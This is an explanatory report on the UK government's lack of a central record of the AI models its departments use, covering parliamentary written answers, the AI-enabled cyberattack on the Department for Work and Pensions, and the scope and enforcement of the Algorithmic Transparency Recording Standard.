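# The UK government's missing central record of the AI models it uses

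## The minister's answer and the attack on the benefits department

The United Kingdom government does not centrally track which AI models its departments use. Stephanie Peacock, the minister for digital government, told Parliament this in November 2026, in a published reply to written question 44419. Ben Spencer, the Conservative MP for Runnymede and Weybridge, had tabled the question on 18 November.

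Press coverage followed on 2 and 3 December. The Citizens, a non-profit journalism and campaigning group, and Global Government Forum, a publisher for civil servants, quote Peacock differently, so the entry on Parliament's site is the source to rely on for the exact wording. By then the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays the state pension and most working-age benefits, was recovering from a cyberattack that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, had called AI-enabled.

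Peacock's admission concerns only what the centre of government tracks, and a department may know which models it runs. On the day Spencer tabled question 44419, he also asked DWP whether it used any open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) from a developer based in China. The department replied on 26 November that it did not, according to UK Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). It presumably had some way of checking, at least for models it knows by name. The centre has no combined record of such replies, so an official who wanted to know how many departments depend on a particular model would have to ask them.

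### Models, tools and deployments

An official might paste a long letter from a member of the public into a chat assistant and ask for a summary. The AI model is the trained system that produces the summary, such as a particular version of GPT, Claude or Gemini. The AI tool is the assistant, a product with a login page and a text box that a supplier has built on one or more models. A deployment is one organisation's use of that tool for one purpose, here a department's use of it to summarise letters. If a second department uses the same assistant to draft job advertisements, the government has two deployments of one tool.

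The assistant may use more than one model. Some suppliers send easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. A supplier can also move the assistant to a newer model without changing the product's name or what the official sees on screen. Even a complete list of tools would not answer Spencer's question unless somebody also recorded which models each tool uses and kept that record up to date.

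Embedded models, which are part of software that a department bought for another purpose, make this harder. A routine update may add a "summarise" button to a casework system that has been in use for ten years, and the department may never learn which model writes the summaries. Terminology is a further complication, because official documents tend to use the wider term "algorithmic tools", which also covers complex statistical methods. Departments already publish descriptions of some of these tools under a policy called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard.

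A central register is a single list, kept by the centre of government, of the AI that departments use. If a team there recorded both deployments of the chat assistant in a spreadsheet, with the model version for each, and shared it only with other officials, that would be an internal register. It would be a public register if the team put it on GOV.UK, where the person who wrote the letter could look it up. An internal register can include security details that no government would want to publish, while a public one lets outsiders check what officials tell them. A government can have an internal register without a public one, but it has neither if the centre does not track models at all.

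### Who answers for AI in government

The part of government meant by "the centre" changed in July 2026, when the government disbanded the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The department had been responsible for AI policy and for the Government Digital Service, which sets technology standards for other departments. Public Sector Executive, a trade magazine, reported that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, would work with Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, on a new AI Taskforce, whose main jobs would include spreading AI in public services. Responsibility for the AI Security Institute, the state body that tests advanced models, was to pass to the office that serves the prime minister.

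The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the other departments, has since made AI announcements. It issued one of them, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), jointly with Narayan in October.

Narayan's work includes the dangers of AI as well as its uses. In a written statement to Parliament on 12 October, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) promised to strengthen the government's cyber defences with the help of frontier AI and to provide a specialist team for major incidents involving agentic AI, meaning systems that act on their own. A different minister, Peacock, is responsible for digital government and told Parliament, in answer to the question about models, that the centre does not track which ones are in use. Departments continue to buy AI for themselves, and any knowledge of which models run where is held by them.

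### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

DWP spends more than any other British department. The services that it shut down included the online portals for the state pension, for Universal Credit (the main benefit for people of working age on low incomes or out of work) and for Personal Independence Payment, or PIP, which helps with the extra costs of disability. The main dates are these:

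- Thursday 26 November: DWP detects the incident at night, according to Inquisitr's *DWP confirms cyber attack as Universal Credit portal stays down* (2026).
- Friday 27 November: In a notice timed at 8.11 in the morning, DWP (2026) announces that it has taken some online services offline as a precaution. It is working with the National Cyber Security Centre, the state's main cyber defence body, and the Government Cyber Coordination Centre.
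- Saturday 28 November: The three portals are still down in the early hours, as The News International's *DWP benefits and pension portals stay offline After ‘cyber incident’* (2026) reported. The department, which had spoken of an "incident", now confirms a cyberattack, by the chronology in Semblen's *UK DWP cyber-attack*.
- Monday 30 November: Burnham tells the House of Commons Liaison Committee, the panel of MPs that questions the prime minister, that the attack was AI-enabled.
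- Wednesday 2 December: Universal Credit is back online. Pension and PIP services remain offline, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *DWP restores universal credit online platform six days after AI-enabled cyber-attack* (2026).
- Thursday 3 December: Universal Credit claimants can reach their accounts, but Peters (2026), in *Universal Credit is back online, but the DWP warns of more disruption*, reports a warning that access may come and go. The minister Lilian Greenwood tells Parliament that the department is still working to bring services up and has made no estimate of the cost, an exchange that UK Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2026) records under number 47648.

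Reports disagree about which day the services went down. Constantin (2026), in *UK PM Andy Burnham says AI tools enabled the DWP benefits hack*, puts the shutdown on Thursday 26 November. Faisal (2026), in *UK PM Confirms DWP Cyberattack Was AI-Enabled as AI Attacks Surge*, also puts it on Thursday and reports suspicious activity on Wednesday evening. The Guardian put the shutdown on Friday 27 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *DWP Cyber-Attack Enabled by AI, PM Burnham Says* (2026), and Greenwood's reply to Parliament also mentions an incident "on Friday".

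The services were already offline when DWP's notice appeared at 8.11 on Friday. A shutdown overnight between Thursday and Friday would fit that notice and Inquisitr's report of detection on Thursday night, and it would explain why both days appear in the press. It would not fit Faisal's account, which is the only one to give Wednesday. Press counts of the outage's length also imply different starting days. Universal Credit came back "after six days" if the count starts on Thursday, but claimants were in their "fourth day" without access on 30 November only if it starts on Friday.

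Burnham was more definite about AI than the rest of the government. *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) reports that he first told the committee that "the speed and nature of the activity" indicated the use of AI tools, then said later in the same answer that "we are confirming that it was an AI-enabled attack". That day, Downing Street said only that the speed and nature of the attack suggested AI tools. Pat McFadden, the Work and Pensions Secretary, told the Commons that the department believed the attack was deliberate, malicious and enabled by AI. Nobody in government named a suspect or said which agency had made the assessment. All these statements concerned the attackers' use of AI, not the AI that DWP itself uses, which Spencer had been asking about.

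### What claimants lost and what continued

The shutdown locked 8.4 million people on Universal Credit out of their online journals, the account pages where they report changes and exchange messages with jobcentre staff, according to Inquisitr, which cited The Independent. People who tried to log in saw an error message. Bot Mutiny, again relaying the Guardian, reported that nobody could make a new claim or update an existing one online. Faisal adds that the shutdown disrupted Tell Us Once, the service that lets bereaved families report a death to several public bodies at once.

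On 2 December the department still could not verify new claimants' identities online, even though Universal Credit had been restored, according to *Universal Credit Website Back Online* (Carter, 2026).

Payments already in the system mostly went out. DWP promised in a notice that regular benefit and pension payments would arrive as normal, and Inquisitr put these at about 2.5 million a day. Jobcentres and phone lines stayed open, and the department brought in 600 extra staff to answer calls. But Bureau of AI's *UK DWP hack that locked benefits claimants out of online services* (2026) notes that some claimants reported missed or late payments. Nobody has published a count of these cases, and some payments are missed or late in a normal week, so the reports do not show that the department's assurance was false.

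In any case, the assurance covered only regular payments. Someone who lost a job on 26 November had no regular payment to continue, and could not start a claim online. Existing claimants who could not report a change of income or confirm an appointment might later face an overpayment or a sanction, which is a cut in benefit for failing to do something the department requires. *If you've been affected by the DWP cyber attack*, a guide from the national advice charity Citizens Advice, covers missing payments, the backdating of new claims, how to avoid sanctions and how to report changes. It also includes advice on scams, which tend to follow any event that leaves millions of people waiting for a message from a government office.

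The department said there was so far "no evidence of customer data loss", and Burnham told the committee there was "no evidence at this point" that anyone had taken personal data. Martin points out that some of the affected systems held personal data, and that it remained unclear whether the attackers had reached it. Investigators had been working for only a few days when Burnham spoke, so the lack of evidence was weak grounds for concluding that the data was safe.

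Burnham ordered an urgent investigation into the cause. Downing Street also announced an expert-led review at DWP and a rapid review of cyber defences in every department. Constantin reports that the Cabinet Secretary, the country's most senior civil servant, will carry out the rapid review.

### Which came first

On 26 October, well before the attack, Spencer asked DWP what discussions it had held with the Government Digital Service, the Government Cyber Unit and the National Cyber Security Centre about its procurement of AI products, models and services. The department's reply on 2 November described procurement guidelines and the security evidence that suppliers must provide, but did not mention any discussions (UK Parliament, *Department for Work and Pensions*, 2026, number 38208).

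Question 44419 followed on 18 November, a week before the earliest date that any report gives for suspicious activity at DWP. By The Citizens' account, Peacock had also answered it before the attack. The attack therefore cannot have prompted the question. Nor did it reveal that the record was missing, since a minister had already told Parliament so, but it did bring attention to the answer. Readers of both stories in the first days of December could easily have thought that one caused the other, especially because "AI" meant software that officials use in the first story and software used against them in the second.

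## What ministers have told Parliament about the models departments use

For three years before Spencer tabled question 44419, MPs had been asking ministers what AI the government uses. The replies are the closest thing to an official account of what the centre of government knows. They are short, often a single paragraph, and their meaning can depend on one verb, so it helps to know how departments produce them.

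### How departments write their answers

A written question goes to one department, where an official drafts a reply and a minister approves it. Clare Brunton of the Cabinet Office described the drafting to the House of Commons Procedure Committee in May (*Oral evidence*, 2026). The committee asked how written questions compare with FOI requests, which anyone can make under the Freedom of Information Act 2000. In Brunton's directorate, the same person would answer a written question and an FOI request about the same honours case. Under government guidance, the two replies should contain the same information, although the MP should get it sooner. Ben Worthy, an academic who studies government transparency, told the committee that some departments also use AI to answer written questions. The MP Peter Bedford had uncovered this in 2025 through a written question.

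The minister's duty to disclose information rests on parliamentary convention and the Ministerial Code, not on statute. Under the code, which is the prime minister's rules of conduct, ministers must give Parliament accurate information and be as open as the public interest allows. Alex Parsons of mySociety, a charity that republishes written answers, told the committee that departments are generally supposed to treat written questions under the same rules as FOI requests, and often refuse them using the wording of the Freedom of Information Act. A minister could therefore decline to name a model on grounds such as national security or a supplier's commercial interests.

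Departments can also refuse to answer a written question because of cost. Cat Smith, the committee's chair, put the limit at 140 per cent of the £600 FOI limit for central departments, or £840 of work. Within that limit, officials can do some new analysis for an MP, which FOI law does not require. Parsons added that a department that cannot find information cheaply enough for a questioner cannot find it for its own purposes either. A refusal on cost would therefore be evidence of poor records, though the information might still exist somewhere.

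Ministers answering for the centre of government about AI have said that the centre does not have the information, not that it would cost too much to provide. An MP who gets this reply cannot appeal and can do little except ask each department in turn. By contrast, someone who makes an FOI request can ask for an internal review, then complain to the Information Commissioner and finally go to a tribunal. Warren Seddon of the Commissioner's office told the House of Commons Procedure Committee that 20 to 30 per cent of internal reviews in central government end in a different decision. The Commissioner then upholds at least part of the complaint in about 55 per cent of the cases that get that far. People contest only some refusals, presumably the weaker ones, so the error rate among all refusals is probably lower. Nobody outside government checks written answers in this way. Smith said that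 colleagues had failed to get information through written questions and later found it in FOI responses, and Brunton would not guess how often that happens.

### Three years of answers about central records

In November 2023 an MP asked the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology for a table of every new use of AI it had identified in the public sector. The department replied a week later that each public body finds its own uses and that it "does not identify and track these", according to UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It added that it had not adopted any AI tools itself and was still at the pilot stage. If other departments were at a similar stage, a central table would have been short and easy to start in 2023.

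In April 2025 an MP asked which generative AI and large language models (the kind that write text) the public sector was using, and whether public bodies had developed or bought them. Feryal Clark, then a minister in the same department, replied on 1 May that there were "a number" of them but named none (*Public Sector*, 2025, on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary business). Clark referred the MP to the records that departments publish under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), and said these showed a mixture of in-house and commercial products. The MP could have found a full answer there only if departments had published a record for every tool and named the model in each.

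Ian Murray, another minister there, was more direct when asked in January 2026 how many AI-enabled tools were in live use across central government. He gave no number, and replied on 24 February that there is "no single mandated reporting mechanism that centrally tallies every operational tool" (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2026). His wording doesn't rule out a voluntary or partial count, and he said that work under the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's programme for adopting AI, was making reporting more consistent. But a complete list of models depends on knowing which tools exist, so anyone who read Murray's answer could have worked out, nine months before Peacock told Parliament, that the centre had no such list.

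On 17 November 2026 the Cabinet Office said it did not hold information centrally on specific models because departments buy AI for themselves. Spencer tabled question 44419 the next day.

The reason explains the gap but is a poor reason to leave it. Departments also hire their own staff, yet the government can publish how many civil servants each one employs because someone at the centre asks every department for the figure, in the same format, on a fixed date. By Murray's account, nobody had the job of doing that for AI tools, and counting models would be harder still.

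### The questions about Chinese open-weight models

In November 2026 Spencer asked the departments about open-weight models from developers in China. MPs had already asked about Chinese AI on 3 February 2025, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek attracted worldwide attention with a cheap and capable model. Alicia Kearns asked the Home Office whether it had assessed the merits of banning officials from using DeepSeek (UK Parliament, *Home Office*, 2025). The Cabinet Office received a similar question that day about government devices, buildings and employees. Its minister, Abena Oppong-Asare, cited the duty of confidentiality and the security standards that bind every department (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2025). Because these questions were about a ban, a minister could answer them without disclosing whether anybody in government was using DeepSeek.

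Spencer's wording did not allow that. Each department had to say whether it "uses any open-weight AI model published by a developer based in China". The restriction to open-weight models also matters. A government can block a chatbot's website on its own network, but a company can run an open-weight model on a server in Britain and sell a product built on it without the developer in China or the customer knowing. In the United States, a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in November that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the economy and that much of this use was hard to track. The report attributes their spread to low cost, ease of customisation and performance close to the best available. It argues for restricting Chinese technology, so its judgement of the danger should be treated with some caution. Its findings are about American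 companies, but a British software supplier has the same reasons to choose a cheap model.

DWP replied that it "does not use" such models. The Foreign Office received the same question on 24 November. It answered on 2 December that it does not make Chinese-developed open-weight generative models "available to staff on our cloud platforms", according to UK Parliament's *China* (2026). Unlike DWP's reply, this does not rule out use of the models outside those platforms.

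Suppose a department has bought a casework system that summarises letters, and the British company that sold it does the summarising on its own servers with a Chinese open-weight model. In ordinary English the department is probably using that model, and on that reading DWP's reply would be false. But an official who took "use" to mean the models that DWP itself runs or licenses could write the same reply in good faith. The Foreign Office's reply would be true on either reading, because the model is not on the Foreign Office's cloud platforms. If the company installed the system on the department's own cloud account, the Foreign Office's reply would be harder to defend, though an official could still argue that staff had access to the casework system and not to the model.

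The Foreign Office's wording leaves other gaps. It does not clearly rule out a Chinese model that only sorts incoming emails by topic, because that is not "generative", or one that runs on a laptop or an embassy server, because that is not on a cloud platform. It also does not clearly rule out a public chatbot that uses a Chinese model, because that is not specifically available "to staff". DWP's reply rules out all of these.

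DWP's wording is narrower than the Foreign Office's in one respect, because it repeats Spencer's phrase about models "published by" developers in China. If a company in California adapted a Chinese open-weight model and published the result under its own name, DWP could run it without contradicting its answer. The Foreign Office's term, "Chinese-developed", arguably covers that case. Neither reply covers closed Chinese models that departments use over the internet, because Spencer did not ask about those.

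The table lists these two replies alongside the Cabinet Office's 2025 reply and one from the Department for Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS). In June 2026, an MP asked DCMS whether it let ministers, special advisers and officials use any of five named products. Murray replied for the department that staff may use only generative AI tools it has approved, and that it permits a secure business version of Google Gemini for all official duties (Parallel Parliament, *Department for Culture, Media and Sport*, 2026).

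| Department and date of reply | What the MP asked | What the department replied | Would the reply still be true if a supplier's product contained a Chinese open-weight model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DWP, 26 November 2026 | Whether it uses any open-weight model published by a developer based in China | It does not use them | Only if "use" leaves out models inside suppliers' products |
| Foreign Office, 2 December 2026 | The same | It does not make generative ones available to staff on its cloud platforms | Yes, if the product runs on the supplier's servers; arguable if it runs on the department's cloud |
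| DCMS, 9 June 2026 | Whether staff may use ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek or Grok | It permits a business version of Gemini | Yes; the reply concerns which AI tools staff may use, not the components of other software |
| Cabinet Office, 11 February 2025 | Whether it had assessed the merits of banning DeepSeek | General security duties and standards apply | Yes; the question was about a ban, not about use |

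The DCMS reply is the most informative of the four because it names a tool, Gemini. But Gemini is both a product and a family of models that Google replaces every few months, so the reply identifies the tool and the developer but not the version. It also shows only that Gemini is permitted, not how many people use it or for what.

The Foreign Office's careful phrasing is not a sign that it has a Chinese model somewhere. Brunton agreed with a member of the House of Commons Procedure Committee that replies from different parts of government are not centrally coordinated, so two officials describing the same facts could easily choose different words. An administrator can also look up in a few minutes which models a cloud platform offers to staff, while checking what every supplier has built into every product takes longer. The Foreign Office's drafter may have stated only what somebody had checked.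 If so, the narrow answer is better evidence than a broad one whose basis is unknown.

### How much a department's "no" can prove

DWP could have given the same reply if it had checked a full list of its models and found no Chinese ones, if it had asked its suppliers, or if the drafter had asked colleagues in the digital team and none of them knew of any. The reply does not show which of these happened. In its only other sentence, the department says it applies appropriate security, data protection and governance requirements when it uses AI.

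If DWP did cover embedded models, the timing offers a small clue that it probably relied on records it already had. Both DWP and the Foreign Office answered six working days after Spencer tabled the question. That is enough time to consult a list or email a few colleagues, but very little for a department as large as DWP to survey its suppliers and wait for them to ask their own suppliers.

DWP may have such records. In its earlier reply on procurement, it told Parliament that it checks suppliers' security evidence throughout the contract. If that evidence has to name each model and suppliers have to report changes, DWP could answer Spencer's question properly, but the reply does not go into that much detail. There is some reason to doubt it, given practice elsewhere. *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026) reported from an FOI response that the Ministry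 of Defence does not centrally track the use of AI in its own policy documents.

Some departments can list the tools they have approved and the models they know by name, and an MP can get that information in about a week. No minister has yet had to say whether departments also know which models are in software they bought for other purposes, partly because of how MPs have worded their questions. If an MP asked each department which models it uses, "including any inside products supplied by others", and how it had checked, a single sentence would be less likely to suffice, because the minister would have to describe a method or admit that the department had none.

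## What departments must publish about their algorithmic tools

Early in 2026 an MP asked whether the government kept, or planned to keep, a register of AI systems across departments. Ian Murray replied on 13 February (Parallel Parliament) and began by citing the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) and its public repository on GOV.UK. Feryal Clark had referred an MP to the ATRS records nine months earlier. Ministers have also said the records contain comprehensive information about each tool, including the models it uses.

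Records like that could replace the missing central list if every AI tool had one. But the rules exempt whole categories of tool, including the office assistants that many civil servants use.

### From an optional template to a requirement

The government published the first *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard template* (2021) on 29 November 2021, and for more than two years public bodies could choose whether to use it. On 6 February 2024, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) announced in its response to a consultation on AI regulation that the standard would become "a requirement for all government departments". It planned to extend the requirement to the wider public sector "over time", as UKAuthority's *Whitehall departments to conform to algorithm transparency standard* reported.

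The requirement had few details at first. A month after the announcement, an MP asked whether the Incubator for AI, a government team that builds AI tools, would publish records for its ten pilot programmes. Alex Burghart, then a Cabinet Office minister, still referred to an "expectation" that comes with any standard the Data Standards Authority has designated (Parallel Parliament). That same month, officials opened a new repository for the records and changed the template to separate information about models and datasets, according to the Responsible Tech Adoption Unit's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2024). In May 2024 the minister Saqib Bhatti told Parliament that the first phase covered the 16 largest ministerial departments and HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority.

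The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) defines who must publish and about what. It came out on 17 December 2024, ten months after the government announced the mandate. Until then, departments had a reasonable case for waiting.

Version 4 of the template followed in May 2025. According to the Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), it has clearer prompts and is better suited to pre-trained models and off-the-shelf products. It also separates the data developers used to build a model from the data a tool handles in daily use. This makes the form easier to complete honestly, because a department that buys a chat assistant can describe the data the assistant handles but usually knows little about the data used to build the model.

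Later changes have affected publication more than the rules. The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* lists a campaign in July 2025 to help public bodies map their tools, and an evaluation in March 2026 of the records' effect on public trust. DSIT, the standard's parent department, was disbanded in July 2026. Saran's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* (2026) reports that this prompted an urgent question in Parliament, which put ministers under pressure to clarify their strategy and funding for AI and science.

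### What a record contains

The template has two tiers. Tier 1 is a single sheet for the general public, with the tool's name, a short description, a website and a contact address. Tier 2 has eight more sheets for journalists, researchers, campaign groups and other public bodies. These sheets cover who is responsible for the tool, why the organisation adopted it, how staff use it in decisions, how it works, what data it uses and what could go wrong.

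The fields relevant to a list of models are in tier 2. In the current numbering, field 1.4 is "External supplier involvement", and if the answer is yes, further fields cover the supplier's name and role. Field 4.1.4, "Models", is for listing every model in the tool. Each model then has its own section covering its name (4.2.1), version (4.2.2), task, inputs, outputs, architecture and performance.

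The official guidance, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), illustrates these fields with an invented council that uses a tool to allocate secondary school places. The example record gives the supplier's name, "AI Tools UK", its identification number and a sentence or two about its role. It also lists the tool's two models: Z-NET, which estimates each child's travel time to school, and Y-Admissions, version 4.1, which uses those estimates to allocate the places. A real record this detailed would fully answer a question like Spencer's for one deployment.

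The guidance also covers cases where a public body buys a tool from one company that has bought the model from another. The body should "ideally" describe which company is responsible for which part. A department could therefore publish a good record for a casework system with an embedded model, provided it knows about the model.

Whether a department can get the details it needs for a record depends largely on the supplier. In November 2025 Murray told Parliament that suppliers "are required to provide sufficient information" for the records, with exemptions for commercial sensitivities (Parallel Parliament). The guidance only encourages officials to ask their commercial contact for the information and, if the supplier hesitates, to go through the template together and explain that it does not expose trade secrets. A firm obligation would have to be in the contract, so the scope policy recommends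 that departments make the expectation clear when they invite bids. Contracts that predate the mandate may well have no such term.

According to the guidance, most teams need only three to five hours to write a record once they have the information. Collecting the information takes longer, and getting approval from the legal, communications and senior leadership teams may too.

### Which organisations must publish

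The mandate applies to ministerial departments, non-ministerial departments and those arm's-length bodies that provide public or frontline services or routinely deal with the public. The scope policy gives the Prison and Probation Service as an example of a body that must publish, and the National Infrastructure Commission as one that probably doesn't have to. It also excludes any organisation that the Freedom of Information Act does not cover, such as the intelligence agencies.

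All other public sector organisations may publish records but do not have to. In a written record of February 2026, a minister described the standard as "recommended as best practice" for them (UK Parliament). Some councils have published records, including Camden in London, which has one for RentSense, a tool that identifies tenants who are falling behind with their rent. In May 2025 the Government Digital Service counted ten recent records from councils and devolved administrations, a small number given that the United Kingdom has several hundred councils.

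Police forces have published even less. England and Wales have 43 territorial forces, but DSIT's *Response* (2024) to an FOI request listed only two police records in September 2024, one from Hampshire and Thames Valley and one from West Midlands. DSIT said that policing is operationally independent of government and that the standard was not mandatory for forces "at present". All chief constables have signed a separate covenant on AI, which in DSIT's view adopts many of the standard's features.

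For NHS hospital trusts, publishing a record is only good practice, because they are neither government departments nor arm's-length bodies as the scope policy defines them. The policy lists an algorithm that reviews X-rays to help with diagnosis among the tools that need a record, but a hospital trust would normally run such a tool. A patient could therefore find no record of the software used to analyse their scan.

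### Which tools need a record

Tools need a record if they "have a significant influence on a decision-making process with public effect" or "directly interact with the general public".

Under the first test, a tool has significant influence if it meaningfully assists a decision, even when an official makes the final choice, so software that only sorts cases into a queue can qualify. Public effect means an impact on people outside government, whatever their nationality and wherever they live. It includes processing information that people send in with an application, complaint or consultation response.

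Whether a tool needs a record depends on how it is used. A program that turns handwriting into text needs no record if archivists use it on old documents, but it may need one if a department uses it on paper application forms, because someone whose handwriting it reads badly could lose out.

Models that support general policy-making are usually outside the rules too. DWP lists some of these models separately in *Business Critical Models in the Department for Work and Pensions*, which was up to date as of June 2026. The list includes a forecast of spending on the Restart employment programme and a calculation of what DWP charges HMRC for administering the benefits paid from the National Insurance Fund. It uses "model" in the older sense of a set of calculations, so it doesn't show whether DWP uses AI models such as GPT or Claude.

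The requirement starts when a tool reaches the pilot stage and continues while the tool is in live use. Teams may submit a record earlier. When a department retires a tool, it must submit an updated record with the phase changed to "Retired", so the repository should build up a history.

### A chatbot, a consultation and a meeting

Suppose DWP builds a chatbot that suggests benefits people might claim, based on the circumstances they describe. DWP is a ministerial department and the chatbot interacts with the public, so meeting the second test is enough to require a record, even though the chatbot cannot award benefits. DWP would need the record once a pilot began, but not while developers were trying the chatbot on made-up claimants. If DWP used a similar chatbot only to help its own staff with computer problems, it would never need a record.

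A tool that summarises consultation responses also needs a record, though the need is less obvious. Suppose a department receives 40,000 responses to a proposal and uses a large language model to condense them for the officials who will advise the minister. Nobody outside government types anything into the tool, and people read the summary before the minister decides. Under the annex to the scope policy, the first analysis of people's submissions counts as direct interaction with those people, which stretches the phrase. The annex's stronger reason is that the tool can influence the decision. If the summary leaves out an objection that only 200 people raised, the minister may never hear of it.

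Microsoft Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's office software, falls outside the rules when individual civil servants use it to transcribe and summarise internal meetings. The annex gives this as an example because such use involves no significant decision and no direct contact with the public. A department could buy Copilot for all its staff and publish nothing if they used it only in this way. The same reasoning would exempt the business version of Gemini at the Department for Culture, Media and Sport if staff used it only for internal work.

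Officials may use an AI assistant for more than the "ad-hoc usage" that the annex exempts. For example, an official might paste a member of the public's complaint into the assistant and base the reply on the summary. Somebody submitted that complaint as part of a process, so on a strict reading this use needs a record. A department could answer that it is still ad-hoc usage, and the annex's example gives departments an easy reason not to attempt a record. The template is also a poor fit for an assistant that thousands of people use for hundreds of purposes, because most of the fields concern one use and one decision.

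For a list of models, the largest gap in the standard is its coverage of general assistants. A department's staff probably use frontier models more often through a general assistant than through any specialised tool, but general assistants are the tools least likely to have a record.

### Exemptions and the imaginary request

Departments can withhold some information about tools that the rules cover. Under the scope policy, an official decides what can be withheld by imagining that the department has completed a full internal record and then received an FOI request for it.

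For example, a department might have a tool that helps customs officers choose which parcels to open. If the department would release the tool's whole record in response to a request, it should publish all of it. If it would black out the features that make a parcel look suspicious, it should remove or blur those details and publish the rest. If it would refuse even to confirm that the tool exists, it should publish nothing. The policy describes this last situation as rare.

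A department cannot withhold a record on grounds of cost or personal privacy, as it often can with an FOI request, because each tool needs only one record and records describe tools, not people. It can still cite commercial confidentiality, but the policy warns against using this ground too broadly and says companies that want to sell algorithms for use on the public "should be comfortable with this level of transparency".

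When a department leaves a whole field blank, the policy recommends a note such as "EXEMPT: National security", which shows readers that information is missing. The policy also allows vague entries, such as a broad summary of how a tool works instead of its precise design, and these omissions are harder to notice. A department with a good security or commercial reason could presumably describe its model as "a large language model" without naming it.

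Security is a debatable reason for withholding information. The guidance calls obscurity "a weak cyber security defence" and says that if a record's contents would endanger a tool, the tool probably has weaknesses that need fixing anyway. A 2026 account on the OECD's AI policy site, *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, gives more weight to security and the difficult trade-offs it can require.

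DWP leaves part of the decision about disclosure to the people who use the tools. Its *Artificial Intelligence Security Policy* lets a user with "a strong justification not to disclose" follow the exemption process in the guidance. Users must still declare their use of AI for official business if someone asks, for example through an FOI request.

The guidance recommends that departments fill in a record even when they cannot publish any of it. The public cannot tell how many, if any, of these unpublished records exist, because GOV.UK also has no record for tools that do not need one or whose records are late.

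### What happens if a department does not publish

The government enforces the ATRS mainly through its control of departments' spending. Departments need central approval for much of their spending on digital projects, and in February 2025 the government added the ATRS to the commitments it checks under these spend controls, the trade news site PublicTechnology reported. *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025) requires a department to publish a record for each tool that the rules cover, or to show how it plans to publish one.

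This puts only light pressure on departments. A department has to explain itself only if its request is rated high on the government's risk and importance framework or has an assurance rating of "control". If it says it will not comply, it has to give a reason, but the answer "will not lead to an automatic rejection".

The timing weakens the check further. Departments ask for money before they have the tool, so most can offer only a plan to publish. Once they have the money, the centre can't use the spend controls to hold them to that plan until their next request. If a supplier adds an AI feature to software that a department already pays for, there may be no request at all. Cheap tools can also avoid close attention. According to PublicTechnology, a digital service now counts as high-risk on cost alone when it will cost more than £50 million over its whole life. The framework also weighs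 other factors, including political priority, but a small tool that scores benefit claims could cost much less than that and still do a lot of harm.

No Act of Parliament requires ATRS records. Ministers announced the mandate, and permanent secretaries, the civil servants who run the departments that have to follow it, approved its scope and implementation. Ministers could relax it without a vote in Parliament. An outsider who thinks a record is missing can email the ATRS team, but has no regulator to complain to and no right to the record as such. Courts sometimes hold public bodies to their own published policies, but a claimant would first have to know that the tool existed.

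In March 2025 an MP asked when DWP would publish records for its decision-making algorithms, including its Universal Credit Advances model, which looks for fraud in requests for early payments. The minister Andrew Western replied on 1 April that DWP was working with DSIT "to finalise the publication" (UK Parliament). He gave no date, and nobody had the power under the ATRS to demand one.

Somebody also made an FOI request to DWP about the AI tools it intended to include in the repository. DWP withheld the information under section 22 of the Freedom of Information Act, which covers information that a public body already plans to publish, because it expected to release future ATRS records. On 24 September 2025 the Information Commissioner ruled that DWP could not rely on that section (ICO, *Decision notice*, 2025).

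Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, explains that Article 22C of the UK's data protection regulation has applied since 5 February 2026. It gives people rights over significant decisions that a system makes about them from their personal data with no meaningful human involvement. They have the right to get information about the decision, make representations, have a human intervene and contest the result. They do not have these particular rights if an official was meaningfully involved, even when AI strongly influenced the outcome.

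The ATRS covers many of the cases that Article 22C leaves out, because a tool needs a record even if it only assists an official. But Article 22C gives rights to the person affected, while the ATRS only lets them read about the tool, if the department has published a record. Some critics therefore want to make publishing a legal duty.

### How many records there are

Counts of the records have risen steadily, apart from one odd figure in Parliament.

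| Date | Published records | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About May 2024 | 6 | Subtraction from figures by the Government Digital Service |
| 8 May 2025 | 59 | Government Digital Service |
| May 2025 | Over 70 | Government Digital Service |
| 28 November 2025 | "Over 36" | Murray's reply on Parallel Parliament |
| August 2026 or earlier | 136 | See below |
| 23 November 2026 | 157 | GOV.UK repository |

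Murray's "over 36" is true but oddly low if there were more than 70 records by then. The number may come from the Government Digital Service's May 2025 article, which mentions 26 recent records from central government and ten from councils and devolved administrations, which add up to 36. Whoever drafted the reply may have mistaken a six-month-old count of recent additions for the total.

Publication sped up when the scope policy came out. PublicTechnology counted almost 30 records published in about two months at the start of 2025, more than half of the 53 that the government added in the year to May. Since then, the government has added an average of about five a month. A parliamentary committee has criticised the slow pace.

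The figure of 136 records comes from Tesseract's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI*, an independent project that collected every record on GOV.UK into one dataset. The records came from 73 public bodies, fewer than two each on average. DWP and DSIT had the most, with six each. The Money and Pensions Service, a small body that offers free financial guidance, had five. DWP pays benefits to millions of people and almost certainly uses far more than six algorithms, so the number of records is a poor guide to how much AI an organisation uses and may instead reflect how diligently it has looked for tools to report.

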